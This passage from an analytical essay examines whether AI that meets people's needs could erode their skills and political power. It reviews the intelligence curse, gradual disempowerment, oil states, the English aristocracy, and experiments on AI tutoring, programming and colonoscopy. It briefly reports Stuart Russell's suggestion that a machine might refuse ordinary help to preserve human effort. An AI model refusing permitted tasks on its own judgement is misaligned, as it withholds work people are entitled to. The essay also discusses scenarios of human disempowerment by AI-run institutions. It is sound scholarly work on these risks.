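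The intelligence curse and the five-step argument both refer to oil states, but they are about different people's behaviour, and either can be true without the other. Drago and Laine ask why a government or company would go on investing in people. The five-step argument is about what people do when someone meets their needs.

Darwin's father wanted him to become a doctor, so the provider's incentives were sound, but Darwin neglected medicine anyway. The reverse is true in Equatorial Guinea, where the rulers invest little in the population, but people who receive almost nothing from the state still have to support themselves. The five-step argument therefore doesn't apply to the intelligence curse in its worst form, because people are given nothing they could come to depend on.

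A benevolent provider would keep funding schools even if they brought no return, but pupils who expected never to need what they learned might still not study. Stuart Russell argues that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help. He told 80,000 Hours that it might decline to tie a person's shoelaces, as a parent eventually does with a child. Such refusals could preserve effort if people accepted them, but people might switch to a machine that helped more readily.

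Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also distinguishes these two dangers. One is that rich and powerful people will have no reason to support public education or a basic income once they no longer depend on everyone else's work. The other is that people who have to compete with AI will learn fewer skills and have fewer successful people to imitate, so their productivity will collapse. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast.

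His historical parallels are indigenous societies under colonial rule and, as a milder case, the samurai, whose swordsmanship was no match for conscripts with modern rifles. The samurai support part of his argument, since new weapons can make even a well-practised skill worthless. They are weaker evidence that people become less capable, because many samurai went on to run the new state.

The two arguments can also apply in sequence. The intelligence curse is a reason provision might fail, and the five-step argument is that people will not recover when it does. Drago and Laine doubt that any arrangement in which people have no power is safe in the long run, even if it keeps them comfortable. Suppose a generous government supports its citizens for two generations, and most of them stop learning to do anything the government needs. If a less generous government follows, they will have little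 to bargain with and few skills to fall back on.

### Gradual disempowerment and the English aristocracy

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture and the economy as well as to governments. They argue that institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run. Armies need soldiers, who might refuse an order, and even an idea that harms its believers needs enough of them alive to spread it. As AI takes over these roles, people could lose their influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. Like Drago and Laine, they use oil states to show how a government that depends less on its citizens can become less responsive to them.

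This argument raises a difficulty for basic income. If a government pays everyone out of taxes on AI, it may end poverty, but it might also make people less secure politically. Citizens can no longer put pressure on the government through the taxes they pay, and the government gains power over them because it can threaten to stop the payments.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe an effect on the recipients themselves, "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people may stop learning a skill because they expect AI to replace it, even before AI can do so. Ben-Porath's formula gives a rough idea of the effect's size. With interest and skill decay both at 5 percent a year, a skill that will earn money for only five years is worth about 60 percent less than one that will earn for forty. A student who expects AI to take over a profession has the same reason to avoid it even if that expectation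 turns out to be wrong.

People might lose influence while staying rich. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a separate way the future could go badly, but counts it as an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose the means of changing the arrangement. That loss is the political equivalent of the last step of the five-step argument. The two arguments are connected because voters who could not understand how AI systems ran the economy might keep the legal right to change the arrangement but be unable to use it.

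David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed the paper with the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025. Wiblin objected that if people own the AI systems, they will receive the profits and be richer and in a sense more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but they missed most of the new wealth and, as far as he understood, ended up slightly poorer. He added that kings once held absolute power but became figureheads.

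The example of the aristocracy is a weak answer to Wiblin's objection. He was asking about people who own the new source of wealth, and most landowners did not own cotton mills. The dukes who owned coal mines are a closer match, and they grew richer. The aristocracy also declined slowly. W. D. Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* (1981) that more than half of Britain's very richest men were still landowners until about 1880, a century after industrialisation began. The example also does not show that the aristocracy lost any competence, since a landowner could miss out on cotton profits by keeping his money in land.

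It does show that people can hold nearly every advantage and still lose their leading position to a group that grows faster. Duvenaud mainly fears what happens after that. He imagines families living in luxury on an acre of land while the machine economy grows around them, until land or energy becomes scarce and others decide that the families are wasting it. Owners who neither produce anything nor understand the economy may then find that nobody respects their property. He admitted in the interview that he had no conclusive argument for this, and said he hoped his amateur analysis would provoke historians and economists to do better.

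His political argument assumes that people without work will be full of energy, which is nearly the opposite of enfeeblement. He expects that if 30 or 40 percent of the population had nothing else to do, they could protest so effectively that governments would restrict their freedoms. The evidence on people without work is mixed. The unemployed of the 1930s generally did not become radical, but Gulf citizens shut out of government jobs have often protested.

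### Replies to the oil comparison

Some people reject the premise that AI will replace most workers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) compares the intelligence curse with the view of optimists who expect AI to take over parts of jobs and make workers more productive. If these optimists are right, governments will still depend on taxing people's work, so the comparison with oil states fails.

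Another reply is that AI developers have rivals. An oil field has one owner and nobody can copy it, but several companies can build similar AI systems. Suppose a company can do a task for $1 that a person used to charge $50 for. With no rivals, the company could charge $49 and make $48 in profit. Competition would push the price towards $1, so the customer would keep most of the gain, and there would be much less profit for a few owners to control or for a government to live on.

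Competition does not restore the worker's income, however, because nobody will pay a person $50 for something that costs $1. It helps people as buyers if they have money from somewhere else. Carvalho makes a similar distinction. His fear that a few companies will control the economy depends on how well those companies are protected from competitors, but his fears about public education and human skill do not.

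*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that competition between AI systems limits how much any one of them takes from people who can move to a rival, even if the systems are greedy and stronger than people. This protection seems to depend on people having something worth taking, because a system would have little reason to compete for people who produce nothing.

The differences between oil states are a stronger objection. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Oman and Saudi Arabia, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. Drago and Laine are more careful, contrasting Oman with Equatorial Guinea and describing Norway as a country that escaped the resource curse through good government.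 They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not.

Oman is harder for Drago and Laine to explain, because its rulers shared oil money under threat of revolution even though the country was not a democracy. They reply that rulers can withdraw such concessions, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts hopeless. The second point is a good reason to doubt that Oman's experience would be repeated, although it is a prediction about AI rather than a finding about oil states. The variation between oil states still suggests that much would depend on the kind of government a country had when AI revenue arrived.

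Writers have also chosen these examples knowing how they ended. Duvenaud picked a class that declined and kings who lost their power. A fair test would start with a list of all groups that society had stopped needing as workers or soldiers, whatever happened to them afterwards. The list would have to include pensioners. They do little paid work, yet OECD governments on average spend more on pensions than on schools. Pensioners vote, and most younger people expect to become pensioners themselves. This fits Drago and Laine's view that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, but counts against the idea that governments neglect everyone who brings in little revenue.

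*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects instead that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. A long pause would give governments time to change the rules and people time to relearn skills while someone could still teach them.

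## Which findings carry over to people served by capable AI

Most of the people in the historical cases and trials received money, or land and posts that brought in money. People with money still have to arrange for their needs to be met. An heir with a leaking roof has to notice the leak, find a roofer, agree a price and judge whether the repair will last, or pay a steward who can do all that. A capable AI system with robots could handle all the upkeep of the roof, including the planning and judgement, and the heir might never know about the leak.

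### Cash and finished tasks

The residents of two hypothetical towns live equally well. In one, every household receives enough cash to buy whatever it needs. In the other, nobody receives cash, but AI does every task anyone wants done, and does it well.

The cash town still needs roofers. If too many retire, the price of a repair rises until some go back to work, a few young people learn the trade, or the town hires roofers from abroad, as the Gulf states did. Even residents who never do repairs have to compare quotes and keep to a budget. In the AI town there is never a shortage of roofers, so higher wages never draw anyone into the trade. A resident can learn roofing for pleasure, but her roof will be sound either way.

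Cash that people keep even when they earn money has only an income effect. The AI town adds a substitution effect, because doing a task yourself no longer gets you anything you wouldn't have had anyway. Poor relief and welfare had substitution effects too, but governments could reduce them by letting people keep more of what they earned. The AI town has no such rule to change, because the quality of the help is what leaves residents with little practical reason to do things themselves.

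Hours of work are also a worse guide to practice when AI does part of the job. A lottery winner who kept her job went on practising it, but a doctor who works the same hours as before and lets a machine read the scans no longer practises reading them. In the simple model of skill, her effort at that task has fallen by 100 percent, not by the 5 or 50 percent that the lottery studies suggest. The evidence that provision lowers effort, the first step of the five-step argument, therefore carries over, but its figures probably understate how much practice people would lose.

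Recent experiments on AI gave participants help with their tasks but not a secure income, and most people in their position still need to pass exams or earn a living. Nobody has yet studied people who had both an income for life and an AI that did everything for them.

### Learning with AI help

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey in the 2023–24 school year. After maths lessons, one group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another with GPT Tutor, and a third without AI. According to Tech & Learning, GPT Tutor had instructions to help students find the answer without giving it away. GPT Base raised practice grades by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent. But in an exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent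 lower than those who had practised without AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

The students with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well in practice as those without AI, but little better in the exam. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. A student who wrongly thinks she has mastered fractions has no reason to go back to them, and a teacher who sees only her homework would probably make the same mistake.

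*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar gap among programmers. The study gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could consult a chat assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this half averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average.

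How the programmers used the assistant seemed to matter. Four who had it write everything finished fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, but scored 39 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, about the same as people without AI. These groups are small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the keener ones may have been more likely to ask about concepts. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which leave people even less to think about.

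Neither study measured whether people kept trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did so in three randomised experiments, for which they recruited 1,222 American adults. Some participants could ask an AI assistant for answers and then lost it without warning for the last three problems. Anyone could skip a problem without penalty, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up. These are the results for the last three problems, which everyone faced without AI:

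| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57 percent | 74 percent | 20 percent | 11 percent |
| Fractions, second version | 71 percent | 77 percent | 10 percent | 7 percent |
| Reading comprehension | 76 percent | 89 percent | 8 percent | 1 percent |

The first experiment may exaggerate the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who could not solve a few basic problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The second experiment tested everyone beforehand without AI. There, people who had lost the AI missed about one extra problem for every six participants, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

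In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people given AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they did worst after it was taken away. Some of this difference comes from who chose to use AI this way. People who had AI but said they ignored it solved 89 percent of the final problems, while people who never had it solved 77 percent, even though neither group had relied on AI. Those who ignored it were probably more able or more determined than the short test beforehand had shown.

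This is the most direct evidence that AI help reduces initiative, but the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately afterwards. Someone who has just lost AI help may skip a fraction problem out of annoyance, especially if the fee is fixed, and work normally the next day.

Other experiments show that AI can help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human tutors' hints. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025) had GPT-4 lead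 interactive homework sessions for high school students learning English.

These results are consistent with each other if learning depends on people doing the thinking themselves. Although Microsoft sells AI tools to schools, its *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) similarly concludes that the danger comes when students bypass the struggle that builds a skill. But many people will skip that struggle if they can. FutureEd describes the working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026), which has not yet been peer-reviewed, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the work that leads to learning. Residents of the AI town could ask for a tutor that withholds answers, but they would have no exam to make them choose one.

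### Doctors and accountants who already had the skill

It is less clear whether AI help erodes a skill people already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after this change. The 19 doctors, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards.

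These doctors were not randomly assigned to AI, so something else may have changed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how much they found. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

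Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Detection fell by about a fifth within a few months, although they still performed nearly half of their examinations without AI. Even at the fastest rate of skill loss in the earlier studies, estimated for the experienced Greek teachers, people who stopped work completely would lose less than 5 percent of their skill in three months. This rough comparison suggests that the Polish doctors were paying less attention, perhaps because they had grown used to waiting for the marker. That would be more a fall in effort than a loss of skill, and a fall in effort is the first step of the argument.

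A Norwegian trial supports this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they had given it up completely. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
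|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. But their trial could have missed a fall of about 5 points among the experienced doctors, and the less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which might have hidden a small loss.

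Longer reliance may damage skills more. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This was a single group with no comparison group, but the result fits the bannermen's loss of Manchu and the Greek teachers' loss of skill. The third step therefore carries over for particular skills, though the evidence is better for people who never learn a skill than for experts who stop using one.

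The findings on unemployed Germans are only partly reassuring about general abilities. The Germans kept theirs, but they still had to budget, shop, fill in forms and plan their weeks. People who receive cash still get this practice, but an AI that plans and judges for them could take it away.

### Skills that other people kept

Earlier elites were helpless, but they lived among people who had the skills they lacked. Winston Churchill could not find his way off the Underground, where thousands of people worked every day. Even the Gulf states had engineers and electricians, although most were foreigners. The incompetence of a small class is evidence of how individuals change when others serve them, but not of what happens when nobody nearby has the skill.

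AI could eliminate the supply of skilled people as well as the need for them. If a town stops paying people to do roofing, its last roofers will retire, and within a generation it will have only manuals and films of people laying slates. These would preserve some of the knowledge, but roofers also learn by slipping and by feeling when a slate is about to crack.

The fourth step of the argument, in which the loss passes to children and institutions, might still be weaker with AI than it was for Ibn Khaldun's dynasties, where each heir learned from a worse teacher than his father had. The hints in Pardos and Bhandari's experiment suggest that an AI tutor could teach a child well even if the parents knew nothing. But even with an excellent teacher, the child would have to make the effort.

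We can learn little from studies of windfalls about whether a child served by capable AI would develop skills, because lottery winners' children still expected to need jobs. Better evidence comes from institutions such as the Qing court, which held bannermen to lower standards than Han candidates. A school that assumed its pupils would always have AI might lower its standards in the same way, without any bad intentions.

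### Rules against doing the work

Many of the idle people in the historical cases were obeying rules that governments had made to keep soldiers loyal or to save money on relief. A well-meaning AI provider would have neither reason to make such rules. It could leave every occupation open and go on helping people who did things for themselves. We therefore can't infer anything about the AI town from idleness that those rules caused.

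A kind provider might also restrict people because their mistakes could harm others. An aristocrat who played the piano badly did little harm, but a doctor who works without AI may miss a cancer. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without it. At those rates, doctors who did 1,000 examinations without AI to keep up their skill would find adenomas in about 80 fewer patients. A hospital could reasonably forbid that, and a city might ban human drivers on similar grounds.

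The risk to patients when doctors practise without AI varies, though. Zhou's own hospital tried the AI for three months, found no benefit and did not keep it. Doctors could also practise on recorded examinations, where a mistake harms nobody. Such practice would have to be part of the job, because a busy doctor with a reliable machine has little reason to volunteer for it.

### Chess, Go and the reasons to be good at something

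Some elites stayed capable because their positions required it. Samurai officials had to keep accounts, and British naval officers' sons had to pass an examination. If machines kept the accounts and sailed the ships, it is unclear whether anything would make people learn.

Chess and Go offer a partial answer, because people kept playing both games after computers beat top players. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in 2016. The website Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members, although many rarely play.

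Top players also improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their moves had changed little for decades, then rose after strong AI appeared, and players tried more new ideas. The study used an AI program to judge the moves, so part of the improvement may be imitation. Even so, these players had a machine that could find better moves than they could, and they used it to improve their own play.

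Lee Sedol reacted differently. He retired in 2019 and said that nobody could defeat AI. But chess and Go generally count against the argument's second step, that nothing demanding replaces work, because amateurs study openings for years with no hope of a prize.

Two features of these games make them a poor guide to most work. Tournaments ban computer help, so a player still wins by her own skill. People also value the contest itself, whereas a patient wants the doctor to find the adenoma and hardly cares how. A society could extend the tournament rule to some offices, for instance by making future judges sit an examination without AI, but examinations keep people able only if the skill is still worth something after they pass. If judges then read out whatever the AI recommended, their posts would soon resemble those of the Victorian peers who lent their titles to company prospectuses.

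Like Ibn Khaldun's townspeople with their fine cooking, people in the AI town might be highly skilled musicians, climbers and chess players, with plenty of initiative, and still be unable to grow food or run a water system. The second step would then fail, but the town would be just as vulnerable if the AI stopped.

### Who would teach people again

In the past, people who stopped being provided for usually recovered with someone's help. The samurai had a new government that was hiring, and Saudis had firms that already knew how to do the work. In the AI town, the teachers and employers might both be machines.

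The US Navy has tried a small recovery of this kind. The Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation made the skill seem unnecessary. It resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because officers feared that an enemy could disable the satellites. Instructors were easy to find because the gap was less than 20 years and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the skill.

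A hypothetical example shows how much a few remaining experts matter. Suppose everyone who has a skill can teach ten others in two years, and those pupils then become teachers. If 1 percent of the population has the skill at the start, 11 percent have it after two years and everyone could have it within four. If only one person in 10,000 has it, this takes about eight years. A small group of enthusiasts would therefore be very valuable, provided there was enough food in the meantime.

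Learning also takes time. In the simple model, a beginner who works as hard as people once did needs as long to reach half of their steady skill as an idle person takes to lose half of theirs. Skills that fade fast therefore also come back fast. But even these can take years to relearn, and a town without food deliveries would have only weeks to do it.

How the provision ends makes a large difference. If a new government or company cut off the help but left people some access to AI, the AI could teach them. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, in *Training with AI* (2023), found that early chess computers could stand in for human training partners, which especially helped players who lacked good ones. If the AI failed completely, people would lose its teaching along with its cooking and roof repairs. Early warning would help in either case, if people believed it.

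The fifth step, that people do not recover, is therefore more plausible for a population served by AI than for any group in the earlier cases, although only Nauru comes close to testing it. If the Norwegian doctors lost anything, they recovered it in hospitals full of colleagues who could do the job.

### Findings that carry over

The judgements in this table depend on whether the cause of each finding would still be present if AI did the work:

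| Earlier finding | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with unearned income work somewhat less | In part | The direction should hold, but AI also lowers the practical reward for doing a task yourself |
| Poor relief and welfare discouraged work by withdrawing benefits as earnings rose | No | A provider can keep helping people who do more for themselves |
| Bannermen and others stayed idle because rules barred them from other work | No | A benevolent provider does not need such rules to secure loyalty, though it might restrict people for safety |
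| Particular skills fade when people stop using them | Yes | The accountants lost routine skills after long reliance on automation |
| Young people neglect skills they do not expect to need | Yes | AI can remove the need for far more skills than an inheritance or a government job did |
| Unemployed Germans kept their general abilities | In part | They still planned and managed their own lives |
| Some people with secure incomes took up demanding work | In part | Chess and Go suggest that many still would, but their new skills might not keep a society running |
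| Posts and examinations kept some elites capable | In part | They work only where people still have to use the skill themselves |
| Lottery winners' children did as well as other children | No | Their schools and neighbours still expected them to work |
| An incompetent elite did not make its whole society helpless | No | Other people had kept the skills, and AI could replace them too |
| Samurai and Saudis adapted when provision changed | In part | People can relearn, but they had schools, employers and skilled people around them |
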